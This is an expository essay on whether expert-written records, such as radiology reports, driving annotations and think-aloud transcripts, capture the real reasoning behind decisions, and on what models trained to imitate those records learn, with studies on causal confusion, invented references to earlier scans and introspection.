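A model that brakes for the red light and a model that brakes for the braking car fit the log equally well. So does a model that brakes whenever its own sentence mentions either one, without using the scene to decide. The table shows what is needed to distinguish these models.

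| What the model brakes for | The 100 logged stops | Red light, no car ahead | Car braking and red light, but a tester changes the sentence to "the road is clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead only | All actions and sentences right | Writes "the light is red", drives on | Brakes |
| The car ahead or the light | All actions and sentences right | Writes "the light is red", brakes | Brakes |
| Its own sentence | All actions and sentences right | Writes "the light is red", brakes | Drives on |

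A million more stops of the same kind would not help distinguish the models. One clip of a driver stopping at a red light on an empty road would be evidence against the car-only model, but it would not distinguish the other two. Those two differ only when the sentence and the scene disagree, and the annotators' sentences always match the scene. Telling them apart requires changing the sentence without changing the scene.

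Which of these models a real training run would produce depends on things the loss doesn't measure, such as how easily the network learns to detect large brake lights nearby compared with a small traffic light further off. The sentences may still help, because a model has to detect red lights to write "the light is red", and the part of the network that controls braking may then learn to use the same signal, though the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

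### Causal confusion

The same ambiguity affects models that copy actions without writing anything, an approach called imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, which has a lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network learns to brake when the lamp is on. This rule fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the lamp stays off until the car brakes.

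De Haan and colleagues define the problem as a failure to identify the causes of the expert's actions. If the input consists of *n* separate variables, any subset of them could be the causes, which gives 2ⁿ candidate explanations, and recordings alone are often not enough to choose between them. A researcher could choose between them if they knew how the expert acts when someone sets a variable by hand, which is written *p*(*y* | do(*x*ᵢ)). For example, a tester could switch the lamp on and see whether the driver brakes.

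They tested this by adding a number to the screen in several Atari games to show the player's previous move. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but played worse than the network without it. They also cite a similar result from other researchers, who used a near-photorealistic driving simulator. A network with access to the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it needed more interventions when it drove (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

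Comparing a model's text with held-out reports or annotations is a poor way to check whether the model has learned the right cue. Held-out records come from the same process as the training records, so a model that relies on the wrong cue will do just as well on them.

Later work has narrowed the problem but not removed it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where a model learns to repeat its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several other variants, including driving models that have learned that a stopped car stays stopped. Most of these needed their own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The 2026 paper also describes a case where a network can match part of its target exactly by copying its input, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.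 Some researchers instead attribute the problem to the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the model gets itself into. On either account, a model can fit the recordings well while using the wrong cue.

A record resembles the dashboard lamp in one respect. Both come after the decision and because of it, yet during training the model can use both to predict the decision. Take the driving dataset from Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. To write the chains of thought, GPT-4.1 received the path that the human driver went on to take, and had to explain the logic behind it. Each text contains a description of the scene, a causal analysis and a "macro decision". A model trained on these texts can read the path off the macro decision and ignore the analysis. (When Song and colleagues removed the chains of thought from training, the planning scores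 hardly changed.)

A car that relies on a lamp fails if the lamp comes on too late, but a model can write its own macro decision, such as "slow down", before it plans a path. Whatever led it to write "slow down" has then in effect made the decision. A tester who changes "slow down" to "keep going" will see the car's path change, and may wrongly conclude that the reasons in the text influenced the path. A better test is to edit the reasons and see whether "slow down" changes.

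### Scans that the model never saw

Some of what people put into records can't be worked out from *x*. Chest X-ray reports, for example, often include comparisons such as "unchanged from the prior radiograph", because radiologists usually have the earlier images. For a model that receives only the new image, an earlier image causes the same problem as hindsight information, although it isn't strictly hindsight because the radiologist had it when deciding. It can therefore take the place of *h* in the formula above.

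According to the formula, a model that invents comparisons with earlier scans can fit the data better than one that never does. If three quarters of the training reports mention an earlier scan, and nothing in the input shows whether there was one, the loss is lowest when the model mentions one about three quarters of the time.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, traced models' invented references to earlier scans to the reports used for training. They found that 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, contained at least one of 18 keywords such as "unchanged" or "previous". The share that really refers to earlier scans is somewhat lower, because phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine" also count. They trained a small language model to mark which words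 to remove from the reports, and removing them cut the number of keywords by 68.3%. They then used the edited reports to build a new system, CXR-ReDonE, whose output matched expert-edited reports slightly better than the earlier system's did.

However, deleting words can make a report a poorer guide to how the radiologist reasoned. One original report describes opacities in the right lung that "have slightly worsened since previous exam" and calls them suspicious for infection. An edited version calls the opacities confluent and still suspicious for infection, but omits the worsening. A model can learn to write the edited version from a single image, but the worsening may well have been part of the radiologist's reason for suspecting infection.

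*MAIRA-2* later measured what happens without such editing. The researchers trained one version of the model without earlier scans, earlier reports or the section that says which images the radiologist compared. A language model used to detect comparisons found them in 75.8% of the reports this version wrote. The paper puts the rate in the dataset at 75%, so the result is almost exactly what the formula predicts. All the test patients had an earlier scan, so it was reasonable to guess that one existed, but the model could not know what that scan showed.

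The same experiment suggests a better remedy, moving the missing information into *x*. When the researchers trained the model with the earlier material and withheld it only during testing, comparisons appeared in 38.6% of reports. The model had partly learned to write comparisons only when there was something to compare. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with MedGemma-4B. When tested without any earlier scans, the model trained on single images used words such as "new", "stable" or "worsened" in 22.9% of findings sections and 43.8% of impressions. Training with the patient's history lowered these rates to 10.7% and 25.8%.

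Keyword counts of references to earlier examinations are somewhat too high, because a word like "increased" can describe a single image. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used a longer keyword list and counted an average of 0.76 such references per report in 165 AI-written reports, while radiologists counted 0.63.

A model that has access to the earlier image may not use it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that compares two X-rays and classifies the change. Without the earlier image, the model answered "stable" in every case and was right 43.8% of the time, because "stable" was the most common correct answer. A version that had both images but wasn't trained to locate the findings did exactly the same. The full model was right only 48.0% of the time.

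*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* measured how common such inventions are in recent models. Three radiologists read reports on 478 emergency patients. The models had received only one frontal image per patient, and the radiologists looked for content that could not have come from it, including comparisons, side views, patient history and measurements. They found such content in 5.4% to 17.4% of readings for the four open models, one of which reported a conversation with a physician. The figure was 0.3% for AIRead, a commercial model, and 0.1% for the radiologists' own reports. So developers can largely avoid the problem, although the study doesn't explain how AIRead's developers did it.

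The problem persists elsewhere. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, tested two research models on 22 examinations from a hospital outside the training data. Physicians found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the baseline model's reports and in 9 from a model designed to draw on old reports and check them against the image. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but both are high.

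An earlier scan can be included in the input, but the decision itself can't, because the model is supposed to produce it. Suppose that half of all drivers stop at an amber light and half drive through. Annotators explain the stops with "the light was about to turn red" and the rest with "it was too late to stop safely". A model trained on these records will write each explanation about half the time. Both will sound as if the scene left no choice, because the model has copied the certainty of annotators who already knew what the driver did.

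### When imitation can teach working steps

Copying records may still teach a model steps that work. But the model's own text can't add facts to the input, because everything in the text comes from *x*, earlier training, or chance. If the text helps the model decide, it does so by carrying out part of the computation.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task needs more than that, the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of evaluating

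(*x*² − 1)(*x* + 1) / (*x*³ − *x*) − 1/*x*

at *x* = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time never got it right when they had to answer at once. With written steps, each step is easy: factorise, cancel, subtract. Xiang and colleagues also summarise theoretical work which shows that written steps let this kind of network solve harder classes of problem, in principle even anything a computer can compute, if one assumes unlimited memory.

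This suggests when training favours a model that reads its own steps. Let *G* be the lowest loss on *y* that the model can reach in one pass from *x* alone, minus the lowest loss it can reach in one pass from *x* and *r*. If *G* is zero, as in the braking example, the model can reach the same loss whether it uses the text or ignores it. If *G* is large, a model that ignores the text has a much higher loss than one that uses it well. A large *G* leads to useful steps only if three things are true.

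- **The steps carry information that the answer needs, and the model can produce them from *x*.** During training the model reads the human's record, which may give the answer away or mention a scan that the model can't see. *G* is then large for the wrong reason, and the benefit disappears when the model has to write the record itself.
- **The task is too long for one pass.** Recognising a red light almost certainly isn't. Many findings on an X-ray may not be either, which would fit with CheXagent-3B's good accuracy on diagnosis questions despite its near-zero reasoning score.
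- **The order of the record matches a computation the model can carry out.** Each step has to be within reach, given the input and the steps before it.

The cardiothoracic ratio illustrates all three. Suppose a record says that the heart is 16 cm wide and the chest 30 cm, that the ratio is therefore 0.53, and that the heart is enlarged because this exceeds 0.5. Each step is simple, and the conclusion follows from the numbers. ChestX-Reasoner's training text has the same elements in the wrong order. The ratio is a guess based on the enlarged heart, so the remaining steps don't help reach the conclusion.

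Order matters in driving records too. In "the car slows down because the light is red", the action comes before the reason, so a model that writes this sentence from left to right can't use the reason to choose the action.

None of the three conditions requires the record to show how its author actually reasoned. Findings that a radiologist listed afterwards, out of habit, can still serve as reasoning steps if they are true and the diagnosis follows from them.

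### What written solutions leave out

Xiang and colleagues argue that for hard problems, the record usually presents the steps in the wrong order. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. The task is to prove that some choice of starting point and line makes every point a pivot infinitely often.

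The published solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced mathematics, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, while those who succeeded experimented with drawings until they saw a pattern. The solution begins by choosing a line that divides the points into two roughly equal groups. Nothing in the question suggests this step, and its use becomes clear only later in the proof, so one already has to know how the proof ends to write its first line.

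In their notation, a question *q* leads to hidden thoughts *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, and only then to the written steps and the answer together:

*q* → *z*₁ → … → *z*ₖ → (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*).

Textbooks show only the part in brackets. A model that learns from them has to jump from *q* to *s*₁, which can be as hard as solving the whole problem. Xiang and colleagues call the missing part the Meta Chain-of-Thought and propose generating it with search algorithms.

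Their evidence comes from competition problems of varying difficulty. Most models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones at every level. OpenAI's o1 models, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, matched the human length on the easiest problems but wrote far more on the hard ones, where their lead over most other models was also greatest. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the o1 models differed from the others in more than output length, and a long text doesn't necessarily contain a search.

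The best reply starts from two points that Xiang and colleagues concede. For simple problems, such as school algebra, the written solution does follow the process that produces it, and a larger model may be able to carry out part of the missing search internally. In their own experiment, they also fine-tuned a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on written solutions to mathematics problems, and its accuracy on a standard test rose from about 20% to about 40%. When the model had 64 attempts at each problem, at least one answer was correct on close to 85% of them, though some of these will have been lucky. So finished solutions taught the model a good deal, and much of what it still lacked was a way to pick out the right attempt, which developers can supply separately.

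This reply is convincing for mathematics, where answers are often easy to check, but less so for radiology and driving. If an expert decides at a glance, the record may leave out very little, but a model can probably do the same in one pass, without the steps. If the expert had to weigh several possibilities, the steps would help, but a brief report omits most of them. Imitation should work best on procedures that are too long for one pass and that people write out in full because they do them on paper. School algebra is one example. Measuring a nodule and applying a size rule could be another, if the radiologist records the measurement.

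Software can also produce records that leave out nothing important. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) blame the weak link between text and action in driving models on labels that people or other models write afterwards. They replace the human driver with a rule-based planner, a conventional program that checks safety rules, compares possible manoeuvres and picks one. For each input, the planner returns a path and a trace of its own computation, (*y*, *z*) = planner(*x*). They then turn the trace into text, so *r* comes directly from *z*, without hindsight.

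A model trained on paths alone ended up an average of 0.47 away from the planner's path over three simulated seconds. With short texts that gave the planner's decisions, the error fell to 0.28. With detailed texts that also explained why the planner had rejected other manoeuvres, it was 0.26. So in this setting, describing the search helped only slightly more than giving its results alone, perhaps because the planners' searches are simple. Gao and colleagues did not report a comparison with ordinary annotations, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the texts being faithful to the planner.

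They say that this method couples reasoning to motion "by construction". That is true of the planner, but the model that learns from it still trains on the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and could learn to write an accurate trace while choosing its path directly from the camera images.

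## How well people's accounts describe their own reasoning

Radiologists and drivers can report only what they remember or believe about their reasoning, unlike a rule-based planner, which can print out every step of its computation. Psychologists have found that people's reports range from nearly useless to surprisingly accurate, depending on the task and on how the researchers asked.

### Causes that people fail to name

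*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's accounts. It argues that people often explain their own behaviour by judging which cause would be plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds.

In one study, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

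In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs before a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across eight target words, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. (Some of them were probably right. About half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the word pair.)

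People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

To find out where such explanations come from, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and varied five facts in it, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how much each fact would influence each rating. For intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94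 with the actual effects of the facts, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations lay between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Good grades are widely thought to indicate intelligence, so both groups could judge the influences on that rating accurately without any insight into the readers' minds.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate account is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. This seems a fair test. But each of these correlations covers only five facts, and critics who reanalysed the experiment argue that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

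Their studies mostly compare groups, so they can't show which individual gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice, but in three of these cases he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

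People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and a generous count that included later suspicions reached no more than 26%. In most of the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so people sometimes gave their real reason despite the swap. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) later repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

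Choice blindness, as the researchers call this effect, shows that someone can sincerely give a detailed reason that cannot have caused their choice. Confidence and detail are therefore poor signs of accuracy. The reasons people gave for the unswapped choices could still be accurate, and Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that they were false too only as a "radical reading". Attractiveness is also unusually hard to give reasons for. But the people holding the wrong photograph were in much the same position as an annotator who watches a finished manoeuvre, or a language model that has the correct diagnosis in its prompt, because all of them are given an outcome and have to find reasons that fit it.

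### Speaking during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that an account can be accurate if researchers ask for the right thing at the right time. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can say intermediate results such as 315 aloud, but someone adding 3 and 4 just retrieves 7 and has no steps to report. Recognising a familiar object may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its intermediate stages can't be reported either because they never enter short-term memory. Practice likewise makes other skills faster but harder to describe.

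On this account, thinking aloud should slow people down slightly but not otherwise change how they do the task, as long as they say only what they are already attending to. If the researcher asks for reasons, people have to work them out, which changes what they attend to.

Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson often asked for information that had never been in participants' memories. A student who read a story with a passage about a messy crib can't remember how the story would have felt without that passage. Other questions, such as "Why do you suppose you did?", invite people to theorise.

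Both papers discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. Those who left it out said the idea had come to them all at once. This supports their model, but it doesn't explain why the people who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

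People describe their reasoning more accurately during a task than afterward. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people said which rule they were following before they placed each card, and contradicted themselves on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards by a rule is a very favourable case, though, and people who think aloud leave things out, especially when the task becomes demanding. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a transcript of someone thinking aloud reliable "only for what it positively contains".

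The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. They also say their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people who have been coached and are interrupted in the middle of a task.

Later evidence mostly supports Ericsson and Simon on when talking changes the task. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which plain thinking aloud did not affect performance, while asking people to explain their thoughts improved it. One exception is that older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of visual puzzles, for reasons nobody has established. Another is that some researchers have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces, which matters for radiology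 because it also depends on recognising visual patterns.

Thinking aloud can also reveal reasoning that people's answers don't show. Psychologists use trick questions to measure whether people reflect before they answer and usually treat a correct answer as a sign of reflection. *Tell Us What You Really Think* checked this method against recordings of people thinking aloud and found that it misclassified 19–31% of the responses.

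Even accounts given afterwards can be accurate, as Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, scored 0.17 lower on homes and 0.25 lower on films, so the participants' accounts pass Nisbett and Wilson's test of being more accurate than an observer's.

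People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% identified their method correctly. The conditions favoured accurate descriptions, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were already listed, unlike the features of an X-ray.

### What radiologists notice and what they report

Radiologists recognise some abnormalities almost at once. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (*Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, 2022) showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists and 18 medical students for a fifth of a second each. The students could only guess which images were abnormal. The radiologists did better, particularly when the images were upright. When they had half a second, they improved further on the upright images but not on the inverted ones. The researchers infer that radiologists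 take in the image as a whole, as people do with faces.

Experiments like this usually measure performance as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve and 0 means guessing. In several earlier experiments that Bilalić and colleagues review, radiologists reached about 1 after a glimpse. If half the images are abnormal and the reader favours neither answer, this corresponds to about 69% correct.

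Radiologists who correctly sense that a mammogram is abnormal often can't point to the lesion, and they can detect the abnormality at better than chance even when they have seen only the healthy breast. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, found that radiologists could pick up a signal from a glimpse of mammograms taken before any visible sign of the cancer had appeared. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, giving radiologists unlimited time made little difference to the strength of this signal. They were evidently responding to something in the image that they couldn't have written down as a finding.

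The signal is weak, however. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same mammograms twice, seeing each one for half a second each time. Only 13 matched their own earlier judgments well enough to reach 0.6 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement between radiologists was just 0.31. These experiments also show what radiologists can do with a glimpse, which may differ from what they rely on when they have several minutes. In one study that Bilalić and colleagues cite, radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of cancers within the first second, which is some evidence that first impressions guide ordinary reading. If they do, a report may correctly describe a mass but leave out the impression that led the radiologist to it.

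Radiologists also look at abnormalities that they never report. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked directly at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist hadn't recognised it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer, which suggested that they had noticed something but decided not to call it a nodule.

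The boundary between the last two groups is doubtful. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that a single time limit can't suit every abnormality, because some take longer to recognise. The proportions also vary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* says the three kinds of error have traditionally been thought about equally common, while *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of chest CT scans with relatively few decision errors. But it is well established that radiologists often look at the abnormalities they miss.

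Finding one abnormality can also change how readily a radiologist reports another. Brunyé and colleagues cite experiments in which radiologists who had found one lung nodule were no worse at detecting others, but their willingness to report them rose or fell. So if a report doesn't mention a nodule, the radiologist may have overlooked it, failed to recognise it, or considered it and chosen not to report it. When developers have a language model fill such gaps with "normal", as Fan and colleagues did, they give all three cases the same reasoning.

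Think-aloud studies can recover some of what reports leave out. Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020), in *A Think-Aloud Study to Inform the Design of Radiograph Interpretation Practice*, recorded seven medical students and four physicians with radiology training as they looked for fractures in X-rays of children's elbows. They identified four processes in the transcripts:

- seeing the answer at once, which they call gestalt interpretation
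- searching the image deliberately
- applying a rule
- comparing the image with an earlier case

The physicians used the first three significantly more often than the students did. Immediate recognition was more common with abnormal images, and deliberate search with normal ones. Eleven participants are too few to establish how radiologists in general work. But the results suggest that a systematic list of findings may describe how someone reads a normal image better than how they read an abnormal one, where the diagnosis may come first.

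A transcript can record that someone recognised a fracture at once, but the person can't say how. This limit also applies to larger collections of spoken reasoning, such as CheXthought. Myronenko and colleagues asked radiologists to voice as many hypotheses and doubts as they could, which is more than Ericsson and Simon's plain thinking aloud requires. The request may have led the radiologists to some hypotheses they would not otherwise have considered.

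### What a report is for

Radiologists have good reasons to leave much of their thinking out of their reports. The referring doctor wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia and what to do next. If the report also described three conditions that the radiologist briefly suspected, it would take longer to read and might prompt unnecessary tests.

Hedging is useful for similar reasons. A hazy patch on an X-ray can be infection, fluid or a tumour, and the treating doctor may have blood results that show which it is. By writing "concerning for pneumonia", the radiologist leaves the decision to the doctor, who has more information. The hedge also protects the radiologist if the diagnosis is wrong, since the report is a legal record. The same phrase can therefore express real doubt or ordinary caution.

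Standard phrases save time, and readers know what to expect from them. Many radiology reporting systems offer a template of normal findings, which the radiologist edits where something is abnormal. "Heart size is normal" may therefore mean that the radiologist measured the heart, glanced at it, or saw no reason to change the template.

Comparing radiology reports with what other radiologists see in the images can show how much the reports leave unsaid. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared the conditions some radiologists found in chest X-rays with those others found in the corresponding reports, and the two sets of labels differed significantly. Jain and colleagues then trained a language model to read a report and predict the labels for the image, using training labels from an image classifier. The model's predictions agreed with the radiologists' image labels better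 than the radiologists' report labels did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false findings. The model also beat an existing automatic report labeller by 0.14.

This implies that reports contain indirect clues to findings they don't state, and that a model can learn to use these clues. Findings that the original radiologist saw but left out don't account for the whole gap. Radiologists also disagree about images, and those who write reports usually know the patient's history, so they may have ruled out a condition that the image alone suggests.

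### Drivers who talk as they drive

In commentary driving, drivers say aloud what they notice, how they judge it and what they intend to do. One driving instructor, recorded in a research car in city traffic, usually said what he observed, then said what he planned to do, and then made more general remarks. He also described what he would do if things were different, which is hard for anyone else to supply because a video shows only what happened.

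Commentary driving differs from plain thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon cite it as an example of filtered speech, because the experimenters asked drivers to report every traffic hazard they perceived. Drivers have to check each thing they notice against this request and leave out whatever doesn't qualify. Instructors also use commentary to make drivers more aware of their surroundings. If this works, drivers who are commenting drive somewhat differently from those who are silent.

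Ericsson and Simon's model also predicts which parts of driving people can describe. An experienced driver corrects the steering and eases off the accelerator with little attention, so there should be few steps to report. Deciding whether to overtake a bus or let it pull out takes more time and attention, so a commentary should describe it more accurately. Recordings such as those used to train LINGO-1 can't supply the steps that practice has made automatic.

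In familiar situations, it may matter less who gives the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson give "I came to a stop because the light started to change" as an example of a reason that people take from an explicit social rule. They expect people to give such reasons without introspecting, and to be right whenever they did follow the rule. If so, the BDD-X annotators may often have been as accurate as the drivers would have been. Both are more likely to be wrong when the real cause is less obvious than the light, such as a slight movement by the car ahead.

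### When an account written afterwards is true

Scientists and judges have both complained that their written records don't show how they reasoned. In a 1963 talk, *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar accepted that the facts in papers were generally true but argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind them. They present the observations first and discuss their meaning afterwards, as if the researcher had started with no expectations, but a hypothesis usually guides which observations to make. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), the American federal judge Joseph Hutcheson described how he would study a difficult case, brood over it and wait for a hunch, then work out the reasoning when he wrote an opinion to justify the decision. Both men were relying on introspection. The records still have value, because data can support a hypothesis that came first, and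 a legal argument can be sound even if the judge thought of it after deciding.

"Post hoc" only tells us when someone wrote an account. Suppose a radiologist measures a nodule, applies a size rule and dictates both a minute later. She attended to the number and the rule, so her account is probably accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expect professionals who have learnt explicit rules to describe their judgements fairly well, though they attribute this to memory of the rules. If she instead recognises pneumonia at a glance, she can't describe how she did it even while looking at the image. Waiting makes her account less reliable, because she may forget what she noticed and report the usual signs of pneumonia instead. The opacity she describes may still be real and good evidence for the diagnosis.

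## Training experiments that change the written reasoning

To test whether the way an expert explains a decision matters for training, one can train copies of the same model on different accounts of the same images and compare the results. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this test in *CheXthought*. They recruited 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries to interpret 50,312 chest X-rays aloud. The annotators worked in a web browser and dragged the cursor over whatever they were describing, so the software recorded where they chose to point as well as what they said. This produced 103,592 transcripts with a median length of 117 words.

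### Reports and spoken reasoning

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that takes images and text as input, on the same X-rays. The copies differed only in their target texts, which were the original hospital reports, the spoken reasoning, the spoken reasoning with cursor positions, and reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written for the same images. The researchers then tested each model on 300 X-rays, half of them normal, from each of two public collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR.

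| Training text | Accuracy, both sets | Accuracy, NIH | Accuracy, MIMIC | F1, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.3% | 51.0% | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning | 25.0% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 18.5% |
| Hospital reports | 50.5% | 57.7% | 43.3% | 51.1% |
| Spoken reasoning | 52.3% | 64.3% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| Spoken reasoning and cursor positions | 62.7% | 66.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |

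Sharma and colleagues conclude that training on spoken reasoning improves diagnosis compared with training on reports alone, but the evidence is thin. The overall difference is 1.8 percentage points, with overlapping confidence intervals of 48–56% and 46–55%, and the report-trained model has a slightly higher F1 score. The model trained on spoken reasoning did better on the NIH images and worse on the MIMIC ones.

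The results for single diseases vary even more. Among the MIMIC images, the report-trained model found 80% of the pneumonia cases and none of the edema cases, while the model trained on spoken reasoning found 40% of the pneumonia cases and 46% of the edema cases. Both diseases can make the lungs look hazy. There were only about 25 images of each, but gaps this wide suggest that the two models had learned to label similar images differently.

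Several features of the test could also have favoured one side:

- Sharma and colleagues don't say where the correct labels came from. The standard labels for both collections come from software that reads the original radiology reports. If they used those, the test partly measures how well a model predicts what a report said, which should help the report-trained model.
- The prompt asked every model for step-by-step reasoning, which the report-trained model had not learned to write.
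- There were about two transcripts for each X-ray but only one report, so the reasoning models may have trained on more text.

The spoken transcripts are also not a pure record of the annotators' thinking. Annotators followed a framework that required them to cover image quality, medical devices, observations, uncertainty and final findings, and to justify the findings from visual evidence. Asking for justification goes beyond what Ericsson and Simon meant by thinking aloud. Annotators also edited their transcripts before submitting them. After about two minutes, the original report became available in a side panel. The median time per X-ray was 5.3 minutes, so most annotators could check their conclusions against the report while they were still talking. They evidently didn't just copy it, because only 37.4% of the transcripts for images with reported pneumonia also named pneumonia. Still,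 the experiment compares reports with guided commentary that the reports may have influenced, so it provides little evidence about what a model would learn from recordings of unprompted thought.

Training on GPT-5.2's reasoning left the model less accurate than no training at all. This comparison also needs care, because the original model's 40.3% accuracy doesn't show skill. It called most images normal and found only 4.3% of the abnormalities. GPT-5.2's texts were not obviously bad. Three radiologists rated a sample without knowing who had written each text, and gave GPT-5.2's texts 4.14 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.81 for the human transcripts. But GPT-5.2 apparently had only the image to go on, and its texts contained more invented findings, so a model trained on them learns to associate images with the wrong words.

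This comparison doesn't separate the effect of who did the reasoning from the effect of whether the findings were true. Sharma and colleagues could have separated them by having GPT-5.2 rewrite each hospital report as reasoning, as Fan and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If a model trained on those rewritten reports had matched the one trained on the radiologists' spoken reasoning, the 103,592 recordings would have added little beyond correct findings.

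### Where radiologists point and look

Adding the cursor positions raised accuracy by 10.4 points, the clearest gain in the experiment. About four-fifths of that gain came from the normal MIMIC images. The model trained on spoken reasoning alone recognised 35.3% of these as normal, and the one that also learned cursor positions recognised 68.7%. Accuracy on the abnormal MIMIC images rose by 4 points. So the positions helped mainly by making the model less likely to report diseases that weren't there, at least on images from one hospital.

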